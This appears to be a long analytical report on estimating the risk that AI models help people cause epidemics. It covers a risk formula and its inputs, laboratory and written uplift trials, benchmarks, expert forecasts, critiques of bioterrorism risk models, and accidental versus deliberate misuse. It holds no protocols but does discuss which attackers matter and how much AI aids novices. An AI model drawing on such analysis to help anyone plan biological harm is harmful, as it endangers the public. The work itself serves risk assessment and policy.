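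The size of an input also limits how far it can rise. Because no share can exceed 100 percent, the 50 percent share in the third row can at most double, while the amateurs' 1 percent could in principle rise a hundredfold. AI can therefore change the result most through the inputs that are now very small.

### Why the shares must be conditional

Each share in the formula applies only to the people who passed the previous stage. Suppose 10 percent of people are competent and have an even chance of passing each of two stages, while the rest always fail. If everyone tried each stage, 5 percent would pass it. But everyone who passes the first stage is competent, so half of them pass the second, and 2.5 percent of people pass both. Multiplying 5 percent by 5 percent would give 0.25 percent, a tenth of the true share.

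Righetti warned reviewers about this error, which some forecasters call the multiple-stage fallacy. People who split an event into many steps tend to forget that success at one step is evidence of ability at the next, so their overall estimate is too low. Righetti therefore set O higher than the success rate that the evidence suggested for untrained people in general.

Multiplying probabilities can also make weak evidence look strong. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, applied an early version of the calculation to data from an OpenAI study. In that study, fifty people with a chatbot and the internet, and fifty with the internet alone, answered questions about five stages of a hypothetical plan. Walsh treated the scores as probabilities of success, multiplied them across the five stages in a simulation, and assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people.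 The simulation gave 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

An average gain of about 28 percent at each of the five stages is enough to produce that ratio. OpenAI's researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, so chance could account for much of the gap. Walsh's calculation also has no attempt rate, so its figures are deaths per attempt, not per year. Walsh called the scenarios theoretical and noted that being able to write a plan is different from being able to carry it out.

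### The GovAI model

Righetti's report for GovAI fills in the formula with researched estimates for one narrow scenario, in which one of the "lone wolves" described earlier makes and releases a known virus. The attack counts as an epidemic if it causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years.

The estimates combine historical cases, rates of comparable events, interviews with specialists and a survey. In the survey, 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) answered questions related to the inputs (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*).

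Righetti rates the evidence as good for the number of people (A) and for the deaths an epidemic would cause (D), where natural epidemics provide data, moderate for the obstacles outside the laboratory (O), and poor for the rest. Survey answers on laboratory success (L) differed by several factors of ten. Even the better-supported inputs depend on choices, such as whether to include the very rare epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. Most of the historical methods Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic with those included, and 0.4 million to 1.1 million without them.

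The report then asks what would happen if future AI systems crossed two thresholds and nobody added any safeguards. Both thresholds are hypothetical:

- A randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science and engineering (STEM) graduates who can complete the laboratory work within three months by 10 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 11 percent.
- AI enables such graduates to write operational plans that a panel of judges appointed by the US national security community rates as satisfactory.

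The table shows Righetti's central estimates before and after AI crosses the thresholds, with an arrow where an input changes.

| Input | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also get past other obstacles (O) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
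| Attempts per million capable people a year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The chance of escalation stays at 20 percent and the average number of deaths at 2.5 million.

The second threshold has no visible effect in the table because O does not change. Righetti assumes that the people AI newly enables to do the laboratory work are less exceptional than those who could already do it, and so would be less successful outside the laboratory, but that AI's help with planning roughly makes up for this.

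With these inputs, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15 percent to 1.05 percent, or from about one epidemic in 670 years to one in 95. Righetti's 90 percent ranges are 0.02 to 1.4 percent before the increase and 0.15 to about 13 percent after it. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (range 146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year, using a US government figure for the value of a life.

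The two calculations share several of their most uncertain inputs, such as the attempt rate among PhD biologists. An error in one of these moves both results in the same direction, so the overlapping ranges don't mean that the AI scenario might be no riskier than the baseline. Righetti estimates the increase over the baseline at about 1 percentage point, with a range of 0.1 to 10.

The number of people who could succeed rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that seldom try. Multiplying the central estimates for each group shows that PhD biologists' share of the risk falls from about 70 percent at the baseline to 18 percent after AI crosses the thresholds, while the STEM graduates' share rises from 23 percent to 63 percent.

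### How much of the increase comes from the trial result

The first threshold is a trial result for STEM graduates, but the AI scenario changes other inputs as well. Righetti reasons that a system able to help graduates so much would probably help PhD biologists and everyone else too, and the scenario also includes the doubled attempt rates mentioned earlier. Changing the central estimates one step at a time shows how much each assumption contributes:

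1. With no change, the central estimates multiply to 0.17 percent a year.
2. Raising the laboratory success of STEM graduates alone, as the trial would have found, gives 0.57 percent.
3. Raising it for the other two groups as well gives 0.81 percent.
4. Doubling the attempt rate for everyone except PhD biologists gives 1.4 percent.

The effect the trial would have measured accounts for about a third of the increase. Almost half comes from the doubled attempt rates, which no laboratory trial can measure. These shares depend on the order of the steps, because the inputs multiply. Someone who accepts the trial result but doubts that AI would make anyone more willing to try should expect a rise to about 0.8 percent.

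Righetti's own checks show the same interaction. If only the STEM graduates' laboratory success rises to 10 percent, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their attempt rate rises to one per million, about 33 times the central estimate, expected deaths stay below 33,000 a year. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

### A mislabelled row

The label for O in Righetti's summary table seems wrong, which is a problem for anyone trying to reproduce the calculation. The table labels O as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped". That would mean the police and other obstacles stop 67 percent of PhD biologists but only 33 percent of people with less training.

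The body of the report defines O as the share of people who would overcome real-world obstacles, which is the opposite of its label. The report argues that PhD biologists would do better because their work looks more legitimate, and it multiplies by O to calculate how many people could succeed. The label is therefore a mistake, and the 67 percent are the people who would get through.

With the central estimates, both readings give a baseline risk of about 0.17 percent a year, so the error is not visible in the baseline result. The mistaken reading happens to lower the risk from PhD biologists by about as much as it raises the risk from everyone else. In the AI scenario, where less trained people matter more, the mistaken reading gives 2.4 percent instead of 1.4.

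The report also gives three different values of O for less trained people: 33 percent in the summary, 26 percent in the detailed tables and 50 percent in one passage of the text. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the attempt rate, but they matter to anyone checking the arithmetic.

### Why the central estimates do not multiply to the published result

Even with the right reading of O, the central estimates multiply to 0.17 and 1.4 percent, while the published results are 0.15 and 1.05 percent. The difference is not necessarily an error, because Righetti's published figures are medians from a Monte Carlo simulation. In the simulation, a computer picks a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values together and repeats this 100,000 times. The median is the middle result when all 100,000 are sorted by size.

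The median of a product can differ from the product of its inputs' medians or means. Suppose two independent inputs are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9, so each has a median of 2 and a mean of 4. Multiplying them gives nine equally likely results: 1, 2, 2, 4, 9, 9, 18, 18 and 81. The median result is 9, but multiplying the medians gives 4 and multiplying the means gives 16. Adding up results for several types of people, as Righetti does, creates further differences.

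Unlike a single multiplication, simulation shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result. Murray and colleagues recommend it for this reason.

Choosing the median over the mean matters most for deaths, because a few very bad simulation results raise the mean well above the median. The baseline median is 2,000 deaths a year. If the results roughly follow the lopsided (lognormal) distribution that Righetti assumed for many of the inputs, the published range implies a mean about four times as high, or some 8,000 deaths a year. Someone comparing a safeguard's cost with the average loss it prevents would want the mean.

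### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to make their own estimates in March and April 2025. Each expert received $1,000 and each superforecaster $400 for about five hours' work. They gave a low and a high value for every input, saw the results the formula produced from these values, and then gave an overall judgement, which could differ from the formula's results. They then saw a summary of the group's answers and could revise their own.

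| | Baseline chance per year | After AI crosses both thresholds | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 2,000 → 14,000 |
| All eleven reviewers (median) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 |
| Six experts alone (median) | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 → 7,000 |

The panel as a whole expected a sixfold increase, close to Righetti's sevenfold, but from a lower starting point. The experts expected only a threefold increase, partly because they thought AI would make fewer people capable, about 350,000 compared with Righetti's 981,000.

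This agreement supports Righetti's estimates less strongly than it seems to. The reviewers had read a draft containing those estimates, which may have shifted their answers towards them. Righetti accepted this risk to give them detailed information. The reviewers also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. For several inputs, one reviewer's entire range lay above another's.

Four reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to turn to violence, and two thought they were more likely to. Several declined to raise the attempt rate in the AI scenario because they found an increase too speculative. Almost half of Righetti's increase depends on assuming that higher rate. Several doubted that O was a useful input, and one wrote that it was too closely tied to laboratory success to estimate separately.

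Uncertainty grew with each stage of the calculation. The top of the reviewers' typical range was about ten times the bottom for the number of capable people, about a hundred times for the chance of an epidemic, and about a thousand times for expected deaths.

### What the model leaves out

The GovAI figures exclude states, larger groups, accidents and any attack that does not start an epidemic, and Righetti says these threats need separate analysis. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson argued in TIME that the field is "overly focused" on the lone terrorist with a virus and under-examines threats from states and terrorist groups. Al Mauroni, who is more sceptical, welcomed their argument in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* as a corrective to a fixation on pandemics caused by AI.

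The headline figures also include only deaths, so they underestimate total harm by leaving out the illness, economic loss and missed schooling that epidemics cause.

Other omissions could make the estimate too high. The AI scenario keeps the chance of escalation and the average number of deaths at their old values, so it leaves out any help AI might give in detecting outbreaks faster or improving treatments. NIST, by contrast, suggests that developers consider how AI models might strengthen defences. In a further scenario, Righetti assumes that AI or other tools also make an epidemic more likely to take off and deadlier when it does. The annual chance then rises only slightly more, to 1.3 percent, but expected deaths reach 52,000.

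Both AI scenarios also assume no new safeguards, because their purpose is to show how much safeguards might be worth. Anterola and colleagues adjust for how a developer releases a model by multiplying the harm by a simple factor. The factor is one if the public can use the model through the developer's service, less than one if only approved users have access, and possibly more than one if anyone can download the weights. For illustration, if restricted access cut the added harm to a tenth, Righetti's extra 12,000 deaths a year would fall to 1,200. The true factor would depend on how well the restrictions worked.

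### From an estimate to a decision

Putting a number on the risk lets a developer or government compare it with a limit. Righetti argues that both AI scenarios would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people. They would therefore justify targeted safeguards, but Righetti warns against overreaction and notes that the baseline risk is well below that of other public health priorities.

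Other researchers doubt that such numbers are precise enough to set a limit. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a 2025 review, calls current attempts to quantify AI risk "nascent" and describes an alternative that uses broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of exact probabilities. Proponents consider bands better suited to rare, severe events with little historical data. Righetti's main result has a 90 percent range of 0.15 to 13 percent, which would span several bands if each covered a factor of ten or less.

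Anterola and colleagues wanted to give developers a common numerical limit for each type of risk. They produced an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks, where incidents are frequent and some data on losses exist. For biology, they proposed no number because they judged the evidence too thin, and instead used the same formula to identify which evidence is missing.

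## How good is the evidence behind the estimates?

The evidence is best on what information AI models can provide, weaker on what people can do with a model's help, and worst on how often anyone would try to cause harm. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, test the information models provide, and randomised trials measure how much it helps people. For most of the other inputs, analysts depend on forecasts and on methods that governments developed for bioterrorism long before today's AI models.

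### The largest laboratory trial

Righetti's AI scenario starts from a hypothetical trial in which AI raises graduates' success in the laboratory by 10 percentage points. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a real trial of a similar kind in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and Righetti is one of its senior authors.

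The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, while the other 76 could use only the internet. They worked for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no human teacher. The models ran without their safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

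Before the work began, the researchers chose the share of people who completed a core set of three tasks as their main measure. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so, a difference that chance easily explains. Across all participants, the groups did not differ significantly on any single task either.

With only nine successes, the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the observed rates, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 percent of the time, and a tripling 73 percent of the time. A very large effect is less consistent with the result. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the true difference between 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group and 7 in favour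 of the AI group. That range excludes the 10-point gain in Righetti's scenario, but it applies only to the models and people in the trial, and to eight weeks of work rather than the three months in the scenario.

Measures of partial progress somewhat favour AI. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, people with AI were more likely than the internet group to reach the step. On one core task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had fixed in advance.

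Participants did not seem to make full use of the models. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image. People who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a paper for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They found that the models had also frequently given incorrect advice, and that 2026 models were more accurate. Bad advice may explain part of the null result, which many people had read as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice. If so, better models could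 weaken the barrier even if novices gain no practical skill. Nobody has yet shown that they do, since accurate advice helps only if a beginner can use it.

The trial may overstate what beginners could do alone, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. They also paid people to attend, and 84 percent came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions. By contrast, Righetti estimates that most would-be attackers who put in a first month give up before the end of the third month. The trial may also understate what beginners could do, because a determined person could take longer than eight weeks and would now have better models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

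### Trials with written and computer tasks

Written exercises are cheaper and safer to run than laboratory trials, and their results have changed more over time. In a RAND exercise published in 2024, 45 people worked in teams on plans for a hypothetical attack, some with the internet and a language model, others with the internet alone. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the plans made with AI did not score significantly higher. OpenAI's study of 100 people, which Walsh later reanalysed, also found no significant difference.

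Anthropic got a different result in 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan, and one group could use a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against detailed criteria. People who used the Claude 4 models scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic attributes the difference from the RAND exercise to better models. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different participants and graders, so better models may not explain all of the difference.

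Anthropic lists tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence among the things a written trial leaves out. The company had also run a small laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic procedures. It found no sign that AI helped, but the internet-only participants did surprisingly well, which left little room for AI to make a difference. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge matters less than many people suppose. However, a pilot with eight people doing simple work is weak evidence, and the very low success rates in the larger trial suggest the opposite for harder work.

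*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87) on difficult biology problems done entirely on a computer, with up to 13 hours to work on them. Beginners with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The study was small. Ten people did all the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 typically did one coding task each. Some had experience of testing language models, so they may have been better than most beginners at getting help from one.

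| Study | Models | Setting | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND exercise | From 2023 | Written plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI study | GPT-4 | Written answers | No significant difference |
| Anthropic pilot | A version of Claude, 2024 | Laboratory, basic tasks | None seen among eight people |
| Anthropic planning trial | Claude 4 | Written plans | Much higher scores |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
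| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Laboratory, eight weeks | No significant difference on the core tasks |

Chan and colleagues caution against comparing uplift figures across studies like these, because a multiple of test accuracy and a multiple of laboratory success measure different things. The direction of the results is still informative. Results on written and computer tasks went from no detectable help to a great deal of help within about two years, but laboratory results have not changed yet. Laboratory uplift may lag by a generation or two of models, or physical work may be a different kind of barrier. Repeating the 153-person trial with current models would be the most direct way to find out.

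All of these trials used AI models that newer ones have overtaken. They also provide little evidence about people who already have training. The largest trial excluded anyone with real laboratory experience, yet PhD biologists account for about 70 percent of the baseline risk in Righetti's model.

### What benchmark scores leave out

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities, according to a commentary by one of the researchers behind a later laboratory trial (METR, 2026). In that trial, held that summer, novices with access to o3 and similar models did no better on the core tasks than novices without them. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the field, focusing mostly on this gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

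Part of the gap arises because experts write benchmark questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details. Beginners have to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter and describe them. In the computer-based study, AI models working alone often outscored the beginners using them, so a model's own score overstated what its users achieved.

A well-written question also helps the model answer it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories. Each agent saw the evidence available at the time and had to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that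 they had the necessary knowledge, and ordinary benchmark questions often contain such a hint. The test is small and comes from a single company. It also grades agents against what the laboratory decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks.

Benchmarks built from the tidy images and charts in scientific papers may also miss the ambiguity of everyday lab results, so OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in November 2026. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it at the lab bench.

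Another weakness of older benchmarks is that the best models now do well on nearly all of the questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it distinguishes strong models from weak ones. They found that many tasks no longer separated the two. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers believe matter most for real-world risk. A model's average score can therefore barely change while the model improves in the area of concern.

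NIST sees quick tests, such as benchmarks, mainly as a way to rule out danger. Benchmarks are now less useful for this because today's leading models rarely get low scores.

### Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

When analysts lack measurements, they ask people for estimates. The main example is the survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which supplied some of Righetti's inputs. In it, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent.

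The institute then asked how the answer would change if AI gained various abilities. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory work. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

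Taken literally, the experts' answers would then put the risk at 1.5 percent. A later survey casts doubt on that reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, after o3 had passed the test, for the probability of an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was again 0.3 percent. The panels were different, and some respondents may not have known about o3, but people may also give more weight to a hypothetical breakthrough than to one that has happened.

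Parry and colleagues also asked their respondents to predict the result of the 153-person laboratory trial before it was known. These are the median predictions for the share of people who would complete the core tasks:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, although the ranking of the groups is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. Across the two surveys, experts expected AI models' results on a test to come years later than they did, but greatly overestimated what beginners could do with those models in a laboratory. Their reasoning seems weakest where they infer a person's ability from a model's ability, and most threat models depend on the same inference.

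After learning the trial result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The small change makes sense because the definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with whether AI helps beginners. These figures also don't confirm Righetti's baseline of 0.15 percent, which covers only deliberate attacks by lone actors and uses a lower threshold for deaths.

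Respondents expected low results if the trial were repeated, with a median prediction for the AI group of 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. They said they would put the outbreak risk at about 0.7 percent if a new trial found 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without. A fivefold uplift would therefore roughly double their estimate.

The respondents disagreed more than the medians suggest. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200. The range narrowed considerably in the second round, after respondents had seen the trial result and each other's forecasts. Some of that narrowing is learning from evidence and some may be conformity, but it is impossible to tell how much is due to each from the numbers alone.

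Forecasters were more hopeful about safeguards. In the earlier survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to do a demanding piece of laboratory work. The median estimate fell to 0.4 percent if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The laboratory trial tested the other estimates against an outcome, but no one has tested this one that way.

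### Attackers who adapt

Governments were quantifying the risk of bioterrorism well before AI developers were. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security produced the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, under a presidential directive that called for a new one every two years. It was a large computer model built around an event tree, a diagram in which each branch is a possible next event. Experts supplied a probability for each branch, and the model combined these with estimates of the consequences to sort 28 biological agents into priority groups.

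The department asked the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academies, to review the method. The council's committee reported in 2008 that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until the department corrected it.

The committee's most important objection was that the model treated terrorists like storms or equipment failures. A forecaster can estimate a hurricane's path from past records because hurricanes do not respond to stronger roofs, but an attacker can look at the defences and choose something else. The committee therefore argued that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

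In the earlier e-mail fraud example, suppose that 90 percent of the gang's victims use one bank and 10 percent use another, and the larger bank starts blocking every fraudulent payment. A model that holds these shares fixed predicts that losses will fall by 90 percent. But if the gang notices and writes only to customers of the smaller bank, losses may hardly fall.

The committee suggested modelling the contest in stages. The defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and picks the most damaging response, and the defender reacts with its remaining resources. An analyst can then compare investments by how well they work after the attacker has adjusted.

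The committee also criticized the department for false precision. The department had asked experts for a range of probabilities at each branch. If an expert thinks a chance is equally likely to be 10 or 30 percent, the average result is the same as if they had said 20, so asking for ranges did not change the average. The model of how disease spreads needed data that did not exist. The department also published only relative scores, without the figure needed to convert them back to absolute values, so readers could not tell how large any risk was or reproduce a result.

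The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, made the related complaint that the official approach emphasised vulnerabilities and severe scenarios but paid little attention to what was known about adversaries' intentions. As a result, it said, the approach did not show how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other threats. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, the Department of Homeland Security thanked the council and promised to adopt any of its advice that was credible and substantiated.

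Much of the 2008 critique applies to current work on AI. Righetti's attempt rate and the share of people who get past the police and other obstacles are both inputs. The AI scenario does let the attempt rate rise as the task gets easier, so it models, to a small extent, how attackers respond to circumstances. But the formula counts the full fall in risk from the modelled scenario as the benefit of a developer's safeguard, even if some attackers would switch to another company's model or another kind of attack.

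Modelling attackers as perfect strategists would introduce other errors, because many real plotters are impulsive, poorly informed or attached to one idea. A strategic model also requires assumptions about what the attacker wants, which is about as uncertain as the attempt rate. Strategic modelling probably suits states and organised groups better than the lone individuals in the GovAI model.

### The sceptical case and the later evidence

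Peppin and colleagues argued most fully that the field's claims went beyond its evidence. Several of them worked at the AI company Cohere, and others at universities and research institutes. A version of their paper appeared at a leading conference on AI and accountability in 2025.

Peppin and colleagues examined two ways in which AI might add to the danger. The first was that language models could help people find information and plan. They argued that the studies that properly compared these models with internet access alone had found no significant uplift, and that getting information is only an early step in a long process. No study had connected better information with success at the later steps. The second was that specialised biological tools could help people design something harmful. These tools were unreliable outside the conditions they were built for, short of data, and useful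 mainly to people who already had considerable skill and resources. Peppin and colleagues concluded that AI-related biological harm was a future risk and that calling it an immediate threat went beyond the evidence. They also wrote that dismissing the possibility would be irresponsible.

Most of this was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024, but it relied too heavily on small studies that found no significant difference. Such studies may be unable to detect a difference, so a handful of them is weak evidence that AI makes none. The paper's summary also says that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, yet it describes the statistical significance of one of them, Anthropic's test of Claude 3, as unclear.

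Later results contradict the part of the argument about information. Anthropic's planning trial and the computer-based study both tested models one or two generations newer and found large gains over using the internet. The claim about biological tools is also out of date. Chan and colleagues describe AI-designed sequences that work in the laboratory, though they note that no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to experimental confirmation.

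The call to study the whole chain has held up much better. The 153-person trial was the kind of test that Peppin and colleagues had asked for, and in it, strong performance on paper did not carry over to laboratory work. But the trial tested separate pieces of that work, and no public study yet follows the chain from beginning to end. A complete rehearsal would be dangerous, and it is hard to see how anyone could run one responsibly.

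The two sides' remaining disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, prefer to err on the side of safety when data are scarce. They point out that a developer can compare its limit with either the average estimate of uplift or the top of the plausible range. For the pooled result of the laboratory trial, those figures are 1.4 and 2.6, so a developer with a limit of twofold uplift would be under it using the average but over it using the top of the range.

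### Which inputs dominate the uncertainty

The attempt rate is the largest source of uncertainty that anyone has quantified. For science and engineering graduates, the top of Righetti's range is 100 times the bottom, while the top of the range for the pooled estimate of uplift from mid-2025 models is only about 3.5 times the bottom. When independent estimates are multiplied, each contributes to the total spread roughly in proportion to the square of its range's width on a logarithmic scale. By that measure, the attempt rate contributes about 13 times as much uncertainty as the uplift, so even a perfect repeat of the trial with the same models would barely narrow the final estimate.

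Uplift from current models and help to trained biologists are both much less certain than that comparison implies, because no public laboratory trial of similar size has measured either. The estimate of the chance that a completed attack becomes an epidemic is also poorly supported, while the estimates of the number of people with enough money and of the average deaths are better supported.

A few months of funded research would improve the estimate of uplift, but no experiment can do the same for the attempt rate. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes tend to give a very broad plausible range instead of a clear line, and that developers fall back on capability thresholds as an imperfect substitute.

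*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) adds that analysts of AI risk often can't list all the events they need to consider, let alone estimate their probabilities. People tend to assume that nothing worse can happen than what already has. The paper proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team, working like insurance underwriters, estimate the likelihood and cost of each. This would uncover omissions that the usual formula can't, because a scenario nobody has thought of adds nothing to the total. The underwriters would still have to choose an attempt rate based on the same sparse records.

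## How does accidental misuse differ from deliberate misuse, and can the two be told apart?

Misuse of an AI system is deliberate if the user intends to cause biological harm, and accidental if it leads to such harm without the user intending it. The GovAI model and most developers' thresholds concern deliberate misuse. Accidents need a different model because far more people could cause one, and nearly all of them would want to avoid it.

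### Intent, knowledge and the cases in between

Accidental and deliberate misuse differ in more than intent, since people who mean no harm vary in how much they know about the danger. The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law published by the American Law Institute in 1962, distinguishes four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Suppose a researcher asks an AI model whether a sample is safe to handle on an open bench. The model wrongly answers yes, the researcher goes ahead, and a colleague falls ill.

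| State of mind | What the researcher wants | What the researcher knows |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The colleague to fall ill | That the sample could cause illness |
| Knowledge | To finish the work | That somebody will almost certainly fall ill |
| Recklessness | To finish the work | That the answer may well be wrong, and goes ahead anyway |
| Negligence | To finish the work | Nothing of the danger, though a careful researcher would have noticed it |
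| No fault | To finish the work | Nothing of the danger, and a careful researcher would have missed it too |

The first row is deliberate misuse and the last three are accidental. The second is hard to classify because the researcher does not want the harm but accepts it as a consequence of finishing. A threat model should probably group this person with the deliberate misusers, since they would learn nothing new from a warning. Warnings help most in cases of negligence. A reckless user has already ignored one doubt and may need a supervisor or a rule.

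The hostile intent may also belong to someone other than the user. Many Biopreparat scientists did not know the organization's hostile purpose. If one of them had used an AI model, an analyst who looked only at the user would have found no hostile intent. The analyst also has to ask who will control the results.

A single event can involve both hostile intent and an accident. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, part of an illegal weapons programme, accidentally released bacteria that killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders argued about the cause for more than a decade.

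The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, noted in its *Request for Comments on the AISI Draft Document* (2024) that malicious people who use powerful models carelessly can also make AI accidents more likely.

### The conflict in NIST's draft

NIST's 2025 draft on misuse gives developers conflicting directions about accidents. NIST states in a footnote to the scope section that the guideline "does not cover risks from accidental AI harms to public safety." But in Appendix D, on chemical and biological risks, it suggests that organisations consider "unintentional harm from researchers or organizations lacking sufficient safety expertise or oversight."

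NIST's definition of misuse risk covers only deliberate misuse, so it also excludes careless researchers. This makes it difficult to reconcile the passages by taking "accidental AI harms" to mean only malfunctions of the AI system. The conflict may be a drafting error, since NIST warns that some section numbers and cross-references in the appendix may not match the main text.

In the appendix, NIST says only that organisations "may also consider" accidents. None of its example actors is a careless researcher, and its advice on barriers and tests is mostly about attackers. A developer could leave accidents out of its threat profiles and still claim to have followed the guideline.

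NIST's first draft, from July 2024, also excluded accidental misuse in a footnote. In *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NIST either to cover accidental misuse or to state the limit in the title and address accidents in a separate document. The centre thought assessments should consider whether a model makes disasters more likely "regardless of human intent", and noted that the presidential order behind the guideline did not restrict it to deliberate misuse. The second draft kept the title and the footnote, and added little on accidents beyond the sentence in Appendix D.

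*Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Mount, 2026) has a similar emphasis. It reports that experts who met in June 2025 under the Federation of American Scientists discussed how to identify threats, "particularly deliberate misuse".

### The case for taking accidents seriously

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security returned to the subject in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), its comments on NIST's second draft. It argued that "a significant share of misuse cases will be well-intentioned, accidental harm," citing the history of dual-use laboratory research and the overwhelming number of people who use AI models for beneficial work.

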